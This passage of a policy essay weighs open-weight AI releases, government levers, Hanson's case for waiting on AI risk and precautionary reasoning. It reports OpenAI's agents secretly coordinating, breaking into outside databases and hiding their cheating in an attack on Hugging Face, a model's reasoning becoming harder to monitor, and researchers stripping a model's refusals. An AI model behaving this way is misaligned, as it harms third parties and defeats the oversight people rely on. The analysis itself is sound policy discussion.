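| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI, models released January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, two models from 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
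| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, with GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI and Epoch AI used different tests for hacking, so their figures don't show whether the gap between open and closed models is shrinking. AISI also warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that had made unusually large advances.

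AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Companies that can use the best closed models have some months to find and fix their software's flaws before attackers get a similar model without safeguards. But a fix protects people only once they have installed it. The developers of the Firefox browser publish their code, so an attacker can study a security fix to learn what was wrong. Epoch AI reported in late October that GLM-5.3 could turn these fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

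These lags apply to a company at the frontier. A developer of open-weight models gains much less time by holding back, because others are close behind it. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released two weeks earlier, scored 149.9. If 8 points correspond to four months, the difference equals less than one month, and the margins of error overlap almost completely. Moonshot could hardly have kept that level of ability from the public on its own.

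### The dispute over open weights in 2026

Meta unintentionally ran a similar test in April 2026, when it launched Muse Spark as a closed model after years of concentrating on open ones. Khaleej Times' *Meta unveils new 'open' AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026) describes this as a departure from Llama, which had fallen behind the rest of the industry. Within three weeks, Moonshot and DeepSeek had published new models, so people who wanted open weights still had plenty to choose from. Because Llama was already behind, however, this does not show what would happen if a leading publisher of open weights stopped.

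Chinese developers have become the leading publishers of open-weight models. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a proposal from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, gives figures on their popularity and licensing. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face and American ones for 36.5 per cent. Among releases with more than 20 billion weights, 81 per cent of the Chinese models had an MIT or Apache 2.0 licence, compared with 29 per cent of the American ones. By April 2026, Chinese developers' models also handled more than 45 per cent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects programmers to many different models. OpenRouter's customers tend to compare models and switch between them, so the Chinese share of all AI use is probably much lower.

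American officials considered both restricting these models and testing them. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the White House could impose sanctions on Chinese developers. The year before, the Commerce Department had considered adding several of them to its Entity List, which would have effectively barred American companies from using their models without a licence.

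Anthropic and Nvidia opposed a blanket ban that month. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that his company had never advocated one, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wanted the government to control exports of advanced chips, require safety tests for all sufficiently powerful models, open or closed, and prevent large-scale distillation, which is training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model to build Kimi K3. If he was right, a company that withholds its weights can still help competitors catch up by selling access to its model's answers.

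Each company also had a commercial interest. Anthropic's rules would burden competitors that publish strong models, while Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs one. Both agreed that a general ban would go too far, which is still informative because Anthropic would probably gain customers from one.

CAISI tested Chinese models after their developers had released them. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and AISI later tested Kimi K3 together. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 and helped with attacks without refusing. These tests can warn defenders, but they come too late to stop a release. The White House also had a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking abilities of certain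 closed models, but as of August it reportedly did not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

An attack on Hugging Face's systems by OpenAI's agents in July gave supporters of open models a good example. When the company's staff asked leading closed models for help analysing the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the staff finished the work with the open model GLM-5.2 on their own servers. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems able to stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted by The Next Web replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders, because criminal gangs, unlike hospitals, can change their methods in a week.

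In August, Z.ai had to decide whether to release the weights of GLM-5.3, the kind of choice that the unilateralist's curse describes. The model card for *GLM-5.3* states that the model's hacking ability grew faster than the company expected during the later stages of training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company's safety checks delayed the release of the weights by two weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic were more cautious. Both required organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

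Z.ai could have treated its rivals' caution as evidence that publication was too risky. That evidence was weaker than in the theoretical model, though, because OpenAI and Anthropic earn money by controlling access, so their restrictions don't just reflect their views on safety. Z.ai had the opposite incentive, since publishing strong models attracts users.

Anthropic then tested the published model. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 produced complete attacks on part of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference small enough to be chance. Anthropic's researchers also altered the weights so that the model refused less often but could still do most of its normal work. Anthropic has an interest in warning people about a free competitor, but anyone with suitable computers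 can download the same weights and repeat the experiment.

On 15 October, Meta returned to open weights with Muse Spark Open. Three days earlier, it had announced two closed models, Wonder and Wonder Full, that it considered competitive with the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* reports that Meta gave the open model extra safety training because users can modify it, and applied release criteria from its own safety framework. According to CNA, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has argued that a few companies should not control advanced AI. But Meta kept its newest models closed, and the open one is a version of a model that had been available as a service for six months.

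### What governments can still change

A government can bind many developers at once. If five of the ten developers in the opening example were American and five were Chinese, a United States ban on publishing would cut the chance that somebody published from 65 to 41 per cent. A Chinese ban would have the same effect, and only both bans together could bring the chance to zero. In practice, a ban by the United States alone would probably achieve less, because Chinese developers publish most of the strongest open models.

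Governments have other options, some of which still work after publication.

| Measure | Before the weights are public | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Makes developers of the largest models assess and reduce serious risks | Allows fines, and regulates some products that use the model |
| Export controls | Can restrict foreign access to private models and chips | Can limit the chips available for running the model widely or training its successor |
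| Control of hosting and computing power | Can stop major sites from accepting the files | Can make cloud companies watch for abuse and close accounts |
| Antitrust relief for scheduled releases | Makes a release depend on an independent evaluation | Cannot affect that model, but later releases may attract its users |

The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from writing technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A model qualifies only if its licence lets people freely use, change and share it. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that require large users to get separate permission, so Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open would probably not qualify.

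The second limit is that models posing what the Act calls systemic risk get no exemption. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴, just under that threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but it would first have to notice the danger. After a model is published, the Commission can fine the developer or order the developer to withdraw it from the European market, but it can't recall the copies. The Commission has more influence over companies that use the model in products such as software for ranking job applicants, because the Act's rules for high-risk products, once they take effect, will apply to these companies whatever the model's licence.

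Export controls are much more powerful against closed models than against open-weight ones. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026) describes how the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all its customers worldwide, which meant that one government had made the choice for everybody. A letter to the developer could not have shut off an open-weight model in this way, and the episode gave customers a strong reason to want open-weight models.

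American export rules generally do not cover technology that is already public. Placing a Chinese developer on the Entity List might stop American companies from working with it, but people elsewhere could continue to use its models. Even if a foreign group has the weights, chip controls limit how many copies it can run and how quickly it can train a better model, although they may barely affect a group that needs only a few copies.

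A government could also require companies that host a published model to watch for abuse, as a developer might through its licence. At least seven companies host Muse Spark Open. But users do not always need a host. Meta says two high-end Apple desktop computers can run the model together, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

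Monitoring only customers who buy large amounts of computing would not help much either. Anthropic's researchers used a smaller version of GLM-5.3 to combine two known flaws into a working attack in eight hours, at a cost of $20.40 based on Z.ai's prices.

The Manhattan Institute proposes encouraging American developers to cooperate by offering them antitrust protection. Competitors that agree to share security information or hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law, which forbids many agreements between rivals. The leading companies have asked Congress for protection so they can work together against security threats, including theft and distillation of their models. Under the proposal, a company that claimed this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each passed an independent risk evaluation.

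The aim is to win users from Chinese models, which many developers choose because they are cheap and regularly updated. The Institute admits that only a narrow range of models is suitable. They must be better than the Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish and unlikely to reveal their developers' most valuable methods. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, the range covers at most that much progress, and it shrinks whenever a Chinese developer publishes something better.

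The proposal could reduce the unilateralist's curse among American companies, because evaluators would judge each model instead of leaving the decision to the most optimistic developer. But a fixed schedule creates pressure to approve whatever is ready. Evaluators could resist that pressure only if they had the power to cancel a release and the developer kept its antitrust protection when they did.

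## The argument for waiting, and the replies to it

When developers and governments set terms for AI now, they are partly setting them for systems nobody has built yet. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks most such work should wait. He expects advanced AI to need a lot of attention eventually but believes people will handle its problems better once they can see them.

### Hanson's premises

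Hanson developed his position in a long debate about foom with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. If a single AI could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, nobody could influence it afterwards or know when it was coming, so people would have to prepare immediately. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, he accepts that reasoning but thinks the scenario unlikely. Without foom, he sees five reasons to wait:

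1. Problems will show themselves in a substantial form before it is too late to deal with them.
2. People will know more later, such as how AI systems work, who buys them and on what terms.
3. Resources saved now will grow, so people will have more to spend later.
4. Useful work on control needs concrete systems to study.
5. Law, competition and social norms already keep powerful organisations under control, and can do the same with AI.

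Whether people get a warning depends on how evenly AI improves. Suppose human-level AI is 200 years away on average. If it will arrive in one leap at an unpredictable moment, it has about a half per cent chance of arriving next year, which Hanson agrees is enough to justify preparing. If it will instead take thousands of small steps, with about half already completed, it might come 10 per cent earlier or later than expected but almost certainly not next year. Hanson thinks innovation usually consists of small steps. The best locomotives, for example, improved fairly smoothly from the 1800s onwards.

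To show why useful work needs concrete systems, he imagines asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. Training specialists in these subjects would have been absurd, because nobody could have told them what to study.

His confidence in existing institutions is clearest in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022). If a taxi company's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to passengers, the company would soon notice and replace it. An AI that ran a whole company or an army might ignore its owners, but human managers and generals sometimes do that too, and societies have ways of dealing with them. If an owner's loss of control could hurt bystanders, as with cars or aircraft, the owner could carry liability insurance.

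Hanson also worries that if experts warn about AI long before it becomes an acute problem, the public may learn to dismiss the warnings. He would have a few people track the problem and tell everyone else if it came closer.

But he allows for exceptions. Early work can be worthwhile if it gives people unusual leverage, or if there is "an especially early choice point". In 2019 he had not heard a convincing example apart from foom.

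### Wei Dai's four replies

In *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, the computer engineer Wei Dai offered four reasons for urgency that do not require foom, any one of which could be enough. He drafted the piece in 2017 in response to a blog post by Hanson and published it later.

Dai first doubts that property rights would survive if AI systems became far more capable than people. Hanson expects people to do well as owners and investors while AI does more of the work. That outcome depends on the most powerful participants in the economy continuing to respect what weaker ones own.

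Dai's next reason is that he expects aligned AI, meaning AI that shares people's values and reliably keeps them, to be more expensive to design and run. If developers deploy cheaper, unaligned systems first, aligned ones may never catch up. Of the replies, this one bears most directly on developers' early choices, because it describes a form of lock-in. One participant in the discussion objected that developers will work on control anyway, because nobody wants an AI they can't control. But a system its owner can control won't necessarily respect anyone else's interests, and the same participant thought full alignment was probably much harder than control.

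Third, AI could gain control of most of the economy before people have time to correct its values, even if property rights hold. Suppose AI systems control 1 per cent of the world's wealth, and the wealth they control doubles every year while all other wealth grows by 3 per cent. They would control about 13 per cent after four years, 51 per cent after seven and almost 90 per cent after ten. A government that noticed the problem at 13 per cent would have three years to act before AI controlled half.

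The economy might change much more slowly than that. The economist Charles Jones (2026) compares production to a chain in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of his article. The tasks that AI cannot yet do are weak links that hold back output, however fast AI does the rest. He expects these links to delay AI's economic effects but not prevent them, and thinks annual growth could exceed 5 per cent if AI eventually removes nearly all the weak links. If he is right, people will have more time to notice problems, as Hanson expects. However, control of output could still shift quickly while total output grows slowly.

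Finally, Dai fears that superintelligent AI could change people's beliefs and values with highly effective propaganda, cults or philosophical arguments. Someone could keep all their property and still be manipulated in this way. Hanson's 2022 essay suggests that people would have AI advisers of their own to defend them. Dai had already argued that such an adviser would have to be as capable as the manipulator and aligned with the person it advised. If aligned systems cannot keep up with cheaper ones, many people will not have such an adviser.

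### Whether money can replace time

In the exchange that followed, Hanson made a general case for waiting rather than answering the four replies one by one. He argued that even if there will be problems worth solving, waiting is tempting as long as people will know more later and can turn today's resources into much larger ones. "Solving problems is mostly a matter of total resources devoted, not time devoted," he wrote. He accepted that some problems take a fixed amount of time but saw no sign that this was one of them.

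Others in the discussion doubted that research works like this, since fifty mediocre physicists could not have replaced Einstein and fifty Einsteins would not have found general relativity fifty times as fast. One participant guessed that a software team's output is proportional to the time it spends multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. If so, it would take ten billion programmers to do in one year what ten programmers do in ten. The guess is too crude to use at that scale, but it shows how hard it could be to make up for a late start if the work is hard to divide. The same participant pointed out that extra teams help much more if the problem needs a single breakthrough that any of them might make.

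Dai objected that talent cannot be saved like money, because a safety researcher who does nothing this year does not create two researchers for next year. Funders can save, but Dai expected that once the danger was obvious there would be plenty of money and too few qualified people to spend it on. Hanson replied that if nobody could move money or talent from one use to another, there was nothing to debate. He also warned against trusting researchers who call for more spending on their own field. Dai answered that he was not paid for his work, apart from some informal prizes, and that Christiano was spending his own money on other people's research.

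Dai conceded that he knew of no really good argument that human-level AI would arrive within a few decades. He thought an early start could be justified even if such AI was a century away, because the safest approaches might depend on solving philosophical problems that would take that long. A clear ten-year warning would then come much too late. Hanson doubted that philosophy would help much and expected people to learn more by experimenting with real systems.

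Another participant argued that if foom and a gradual takeoff are equally likely, and only a gradual one will attract ten times as much money later, today's money should go to preparing for foom. That is a good reason for some people to start early even if they are unsure they need to. But it doesn't support early work on a gradual takeoff, which by the same reasoning can be left to later funders.

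### What kind of work to do first

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in a 2014 analysis for the Global Priorities Project, a research group, that the right time to work on a problem depends on the kind of work. He agreed with Hanson that people see distant problems poorly. Somebody who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may find that it was the wrong one, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that later tools make the work easy.

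Other work is more valuable when done early. A movement heading in the wrong direction gains most by changing course soon, and a student who learns a skill at 20 can use it for longer than one who learns it at 50. Ord thought that an hour spent recruiting people could produce a hundred hours of work later. He added that some research has to go through stages in order, though he was least certain about this reason and knew of business examples that took only a couple of years.

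Ord thought it plausible that research on specific risks was less than a tenth as valuable in 2014 as it would be later, while work on growth or direction could be ten times as valuable then as later. He therefore recommended concentrating on growth and direction for the next decade and on specific risks after that. He still allowed for some early research on specific risks, because a field needs results to gain credibility and to learn which risks are real.

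These estimates assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. Ord took that figure from a survey in which the median expert gave AI an even chance of reaching roughly human level by 2040. The decade he set aside for preparation is now over, and some forecasters expect AI to take over AI research as early as 2027. New recruits have less time to become useful, and researchers can now study the systems they are worried about. Ord's reasoning therefore supports specific work much more strongly than it did when he wrote it.

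### What cannot wait for better AI

Another, newer argument for waiting is that people should leave most problems to a future superintelligence, which will solve them better. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) examine this argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, written for the research organisation Forethought. They expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade, and agree that some work can wait. For instance, there is little point in spending more on searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it far faster.

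One reply to the argument for waiting is that some problems will arrive before the AI that could solve them. For example, a small group might use moderately advanced AI to seize a country. Superintelligence could not then restore the balance of power, because the same group would control it.

In other cases, the chance to prevent a problem comes long before the problem does. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of precedents. Governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons that may influence how many armed drones they build later. The last major treaty on outer space has lasted almost 60 years with hardly any change. Some early rules will probably last in the same way, although others can change within a year, as some AI licences have.

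Some preparations take years even if everyone agrees on them. Countries have to negotiate treaties, officials need training, and political leaders serve fixed terms. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the difficulty by imagining the twentieth century happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet ultimatum. This is a serious problem for Hanson's claim about resources, because a government can pay for more analysis during a crisis but can't give its leaders more time to think or a rival more time to trust it.

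A pause in AI development would need this kind of preparation. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Anthropic called in June 2026 for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier AI work. Governments could decide later whether to pause, but they would need to know beforehand how to check that others had stopped.

The most interesting of their cases is a bargain that people can make only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose a race to superintelligence would give the United States a 20 per cent chance of controlling all the world's resources and an 80 per cent chance of getting nothing. A guaranteed 20 per cent share would give it the same amount on average, but a country gains much less from its second trillion dollars than from its first. If the value of a share is its square root, the guarantee is worth about 0.45 and the gamble only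 0.2. Once the United States had won, it would have no selfish reason to exchange a share worth 1 for one worth 0.45.

The bargain's weakness is that a winner might break it. MacAskill and Moorhouse say only that the two countries could make a binding agreement "in principle". A state with superintelligence might be able to ignore any penalty for breaking it. An agreement would be more believable if each side gave up some power beforehand, for example by letting inspectors into its data centres.

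Early decisions can also influence the help people later get from AI. Developers already write specifications of how their models should behave, such as whether an adviser should flatter a politician or disagree. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such norms could carry over to superintelligent advisers. They also want many people to have access to these advisers, perhaps through open weights, without giving everyone dangerous knowledge such as how to design biological weapons.

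### The developer's choices and Hanson's exception

A decision fits Hanson's exception if waiting reduces people's leverage faster than it adds to their knowledge. The choices available to an AI developer vary widely in how well they meet this test.

| Choice | What gets harder later | What people could learn by waiting | Does the exception apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | Withdrawing them, which is impossible | Whether the model is dangerous and its safeguards hold | Yes, but it favours holding back |
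| Licence terms | Tightening the terms on published copies | Which terms users follow and courts enforce | Rarely, since the next model can have new terms |
| Tools and readable reasoning | Finding staff who can still do or check the work | What the safer design costs | Partly |
| Agent standards | Getting many companies to change together | What an agent's identity should contain | Yes, for a simple format that people can replace |

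Developers must choose whether to publish a model's weights, but Hanson's premises support both publishing and waiting. One premise is that people will know more about the model later, which is a reason to hold it back. Another is that competition between many suppliers of similar ability limits the harm AI can do, and open weights help keep suppliers similar in ability. The choice matters mainly for a developer at the frontier, since others gain little time by holding back.

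Licences fit Hanson's advice much better. A developer can respond to misuse by changing the terms for its next model. Moonshot changed its terms with Kimi K3, though for commercial reasons. A developer has a stronger reason to choose its licence carefully at the start if many outsiders will own parts of the work, as with Linux.

Developers also reconsider a system's design with each generation, but the skills a company loses by relying on agents are harder to restore. In this case, the early choice may be the company's decision to dismiss the employees who have those skills, which can come years after the developer designed the agent.

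Standards for agents come closest to what Hanson had in mind, because each new company that connects to a protocol makes a coordinated change harder. But his warning about ignorance also applies, so the exception covers only a simple format that engineers can later replace.

### Hanson's argument in late 2026

In 2019 Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away, perhaps several. When Dai quoted Christiano's forecast of a 15 per cent chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years and a 35 per cent chance within twenty, Hanson called the figures "crazy extreme" and offered to bet against them. He pointed out that automation had displaced jobs at a fairly steady rate for at least a century.

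Even after ChatGPT's release, Hanson (2023), in *AI risk, again*, still expected the great economic transition "sometime in the next few centuries". He thought it would last roughly a decade, after which the world economy might double every few months instead of every fifteen years. A decade seemed to him plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal alignment problems. Until then, he advised people to save their resources or improve their control of existing organisations, for example with decision markets, in which people bet on the results of a proposed policy.

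*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critical reply from the same year, questions whether past growth rates can predict the effects of a new kind of technology. It compares using them this way to estimating the damage from a nuclear bomb from economic history. Hanson answered in the comments that his critics offered no other basis for estimating how fast AI would change. Another commenter doubted that testing would work as Hanson hoped, because companies release very faulty software and mostly fix the faults that cost them money. A dangerous AI might not reduce a company's revenue until it was too late.

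The facts behind Hanson's premise about concrete systems have changed the most. Researchers can now study agents that write software, use tools and sometimes disobey instructions, so they are no longer in the position of people in the year 1000. OpenAI, for example, reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. By Hanson's standard, research on that problem is no longer early, because the problem was found in a working system.

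The argument that resources grow with waiting has become weaker. At 3 per cent a year above inflation, money saved for a century grows about nineteenfold, but in three years it grows by only 9 per cent. AI could make later research much cheaper, which would partly restore the argument, but AI would also speed up the development of the systems people are trying to control.

July's attack on Hugging Face partly supports Hanson's expectation of a visible warning, since it gave the world one before a catastrophe. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* describes how OpenAI's agents communicated secretly on message boards, broke into outside databases and covered up their cheating. The article finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, and argues that new risks usually look more like old ones than people admit. But Hanson also expected owners to notice such failures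 quickly. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not establish that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

The institutions that Hanson relies on may also weaken as AI improves. Myerson (2026) warns in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* that AI could concentrate global power in a way that undermines vital political institutions. If so, people would need to strengthen those institutions before relying on them. Myerson also considers how to encourage higher safety standards without formal regulation, which would fit well with Hanson's preference for liability and insurance.

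Hanson could reply that the current boom is like earlier ones. He counted surges of excitement about automation in the 1930s, 1960s and 1990s, each with impressive demonstrations. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect continuity. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. If they are right, there is still time before AI transforms the economy, and designing detailed controls for superintelligence now would be a mistake.

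Hanson's argument supports more action now than it did in 2019, because he wanted people to deal with problems as they appeared, and some have since appeared. Companies can test the agents they already sell, insurers can price the damage those agents cause, and engineers can record which agent did what, all without predicting what AI will look like in a century.

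## Precaution when the outcome is unknown and some steps are final

Hanson's advice to deal with problems as they appear suits problems that people can fix afterwards. A developer can't undo the release of a model's weights, so it has to decide whether to release them before it knows the outcome.

Environmental regulators have long faced similar decisions, because they may learn that a chemical is harmful only after it has spread through rivers and people's bodies. Many rely on the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require action against a serious possible harm before there is proof of it. These rules differ so much that two people who endorse the principle may disagree about whether to publish a model.

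### What the principle requires

The United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) contains the best-known version of the precautionary principle. Governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures, but they may still decide that a measure costs too much. Applied to AI, this version would stop a developer from refusing a cheap safety test merely because nobody had proved its model dangerous.

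A group of scientists, officials and activists who met at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998 went further. They wanted whoever proposes a risky activity to bear the burden of proof, and they did not limit their rule to serious damage. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends a version of this idea in which the law should presume that a product posing serious threats, even poorly understood ones, needs regulation unless the company shows otherwise.

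His main practical argument is that companies have a reason to look for dangers if they must show that a product is safe, and a reason not to look if they may sell it until somebody else finds a danger. Under the American chemicals law in force when he wrote, regulators had to prove that a chemical posed an unreasonable risk before they could restrict it, and companies had no routine duty to assess the risks. Basic toxicity data were missing for the vast majority of chemicals in everyday products. The argument fits AI well because the developer is often the only one able to run thorough tests before a release.

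The law professor Richard Stewart describes two versions that lie between these. One keeps activities some margin below the level at which harm has appeared, and the other requires the best available technology. For open weights, the first might allow the release only of models well short of a dangerous ability, because users could add abilities by fine-tuning. The second might require developers to filter their training data.

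The philosopher Stephen Gardiner starts from a rule called maximin, which tells people to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. If people followed it everywhere they would hardly leave the house, so he restricts it. As the philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, explains, Gardiner's version applies when four conditions hold:

1. Nobody knows anything about the probabilities.
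2. The precaution is sure to prevent the catastrophe.
3. The precaution costs very little.
4. Every alternative might end in catastrophe.

Withholding a model rarely meets all four. It isn't guaranteed to prevent a catastrophe if a rival might publish an equivalent model, and it deprives users of the model's benefits.

Steel objects that these conditions make the decision too easy, because almost any sensible rule gives the same answer when they hold. Cautious rules start to conflict once the conditions fail, and Gardiner's version offers no guidance there. Suppose publishing a model would do 140 units of good if it is safe and 50 units of net harm if it is not, while withholding it would do neither. Maximin favours withholding it, because 0 is better than −50. Minimax regret, another cautious rule, minimises the largest possible shortfall from the best achievable outcome. Withholding could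 fall short by 140 units and publishing by at most 50, so minimax regret favours publishing.

Eliminating the worst case is not always wise when probabilities are unknown. According to *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, an article that mentions AI as a possible application, it may be a mistake if it would impose high risks and costs, sacrifice very large benefits, or create new risks of unknown size. Withholding a powerful AI model could have all three effects.

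### Whether precaution forbids every option

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts weak versions of the principle, such as Rio's. He considers them close to truisms but useful, since nearly a fifth of Americans in one survey opposed any costly step against global warming until people were sure it was a problem. He objects to the strong version, which he thinks gives no guidance. Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so a rule against taking risks forbids every option.

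His objection applies all too well to the decision about open weights. Publishing a model could help somebody build a weapon, but withholding it could help a small group with exclusive access to the best AI seize power. If a government takes the decision away from developers, it might become that group.

Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems workable only because people overlook some of the risks. They feel losses more strongly than missed gains, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. Europe was more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef, but less cautious about mad cow disease, so neither was more precautionary across the board. Similarly, a specialist in biological weapons may see publication as the risky choice, while someone who studies coups may see secrecy that way.

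Sachs replies that the strong principle already works in American law. A company must show that a new drug is safe before selling it, and this has not paralysed medicine. Regulators can weigh one risk against another, and a legislature could let a company meet the burden of proof by showing that its product does more good than harm. He does not want to apply the principle to every risk.

Drug approval shows that precaution need not cause paralysis, but it works because legislators decided beforehand which side must prove its case. That choice still needs to be justified for AI. The best reason to put the burden on the publisher is that it can usually release a withheld model later but can't take back a published one. Even so, the standard of proof would have to be lower than for a drug, because nobody could test every use of a general model, let alone every altered version. Patients take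 a drug for a limited set of illnesses, and a regulator can order it off the market.

Steel considers two other replies to Sunstein inadequate. One is to ignore any danger whose evidence falls below a fixed threshold. But if the harms of the precaution also pass the threshold, the principle still recommends both taking and avoiding the precaution. The other reply is that precaution makes sense only in relation to a particular danger. For example, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics before an operation is being cautious about infection, not about resistant bacteria. Steel sees no justification for disregarding a serious side effect just because the precaution was aimed at a different danger.

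His own answer is to make the precaution proportional to the threat, and he defines proportionality with two tests. Consistency requires that the rule used to justify a precaution not also forbid it. Efficiency requires people to prefer cheaper precautions among those that pass the first test.

A rule to "ban anything that could plausibly lead to a catastrophe" would forbid publishing a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. But if a permanent ban on all open weights could plausibly help a small group seize power, the rule would forbid that ban too. The rule could support a three-month delay for models with a demonstrated dangerous ability, with older models still available, because this is much less likely to lead to a catastrophe. If two weeks were enough for the necessary tests, the shorter delay would be more efficient.

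Steel's tests improve the debate by shifting it from whether to be cautious to which precaution to take. But they depend heavily on the word "plausibly", because an imaginative critic can describe a way for almost any policy to lead to disaster. According to the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, scholars of the precautionary principle agree that the threat must be a realistic possibility, not a far-fetched one. They can still disagree about whether a coup by an AI company is realistic.

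### Control early, knowledge late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why regulators often seem to act too soon or too late. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have formed around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called Collingridge's dilemma. One of his examples was a British royal commission on the motor car in the 1900s, which considered dust from unsurfaced roads the car's most serious problem.

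Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies and decisions that would be easy to correct if they proved mistaken, rather than to try harder to predict outcomes.

Standards for AI agents fit the dilemma closely, since control over a protocol fades with each company that connects to it. With model weights, a developer loses control all at once, when it publishes them. Unless the weights are stolen, the developer chooses when that happens and can keep learning about the model until then without giving up any control. The dilemma is therefore less severe for publishing weights than for most technologies, and the main question is how long the developer should delay the benefits of publication for the sake of what it might learn.

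### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists can estimate the value of keeping a choice open. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed irreversible decisions such as whether to develop a natural area. A government that leaves an old forest standing can still clear it next year, but it cannot bring back a forest it has cleared. If the government expects to learn more about what the forest is worth, waiting has a further benefit, called option value, because it can use that knowledge when it decides. Henry showed that planners who work only with today's averages, and ignore what they may learn, will choose the irreversible option too often.

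Suppose publishing a model does good worth 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, in which case it does damage worth 120 in the second period instead of good worth 10. On average, publishing now is worth

10 + (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 120) = 10 + 9 − 12 = 7.

Never publishing is worth 0, so a developer comparing only these two options would publish. It could also hold the model for one period, run a test that always reveals danger, and publish only if the model passes, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Holding is the best of the three options because it gives up a benefit of 10 in the first period but avoids an average loss of 12.

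The advantage of holding is small, and an imperfect test can erase it. If the test catches only some dangers, holding avoids only that share of the 12, so the test must catch more than about 83 per cent of dangers to make up for the lost 10. Even a test that caught every danger would not be worth waiting for if it also wrongly failed more than 22 per cent of safe models.

Some dangers may appear only after thousands of people have altered a model in ways its developer never considered. If publication is the only way to discover the danger, the developer learns nothing about it by waiting. Publishing in the second period would then be worth 9 − 12 = −3, so a developer that waited would never publish, and publishing at once is better.

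A rival may publish an equivalent model even if the cautious developer holds back. The damage then happens anyway, and the developer has only given up the benefit of publishing. In this example, holding back stops being worthwhile once the chance that a rival publishes exceeds one in six. Two developers who both reason this way may both publish, even though everyone would be better off if neither did.

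The table gives the value of each choice in these and other cases. Except where noted, the test is perfect and no rival publishes.

| Situation | Publish now | Hold for one period |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | 7 | 9 |
| The test catches 70 per cent of dangers | 7 | 5.4 |
| Only publication can reveal the danger | 7 | 0 |
| A rival has a 50 per cent chance of publishing anyway | 7 | 3 |
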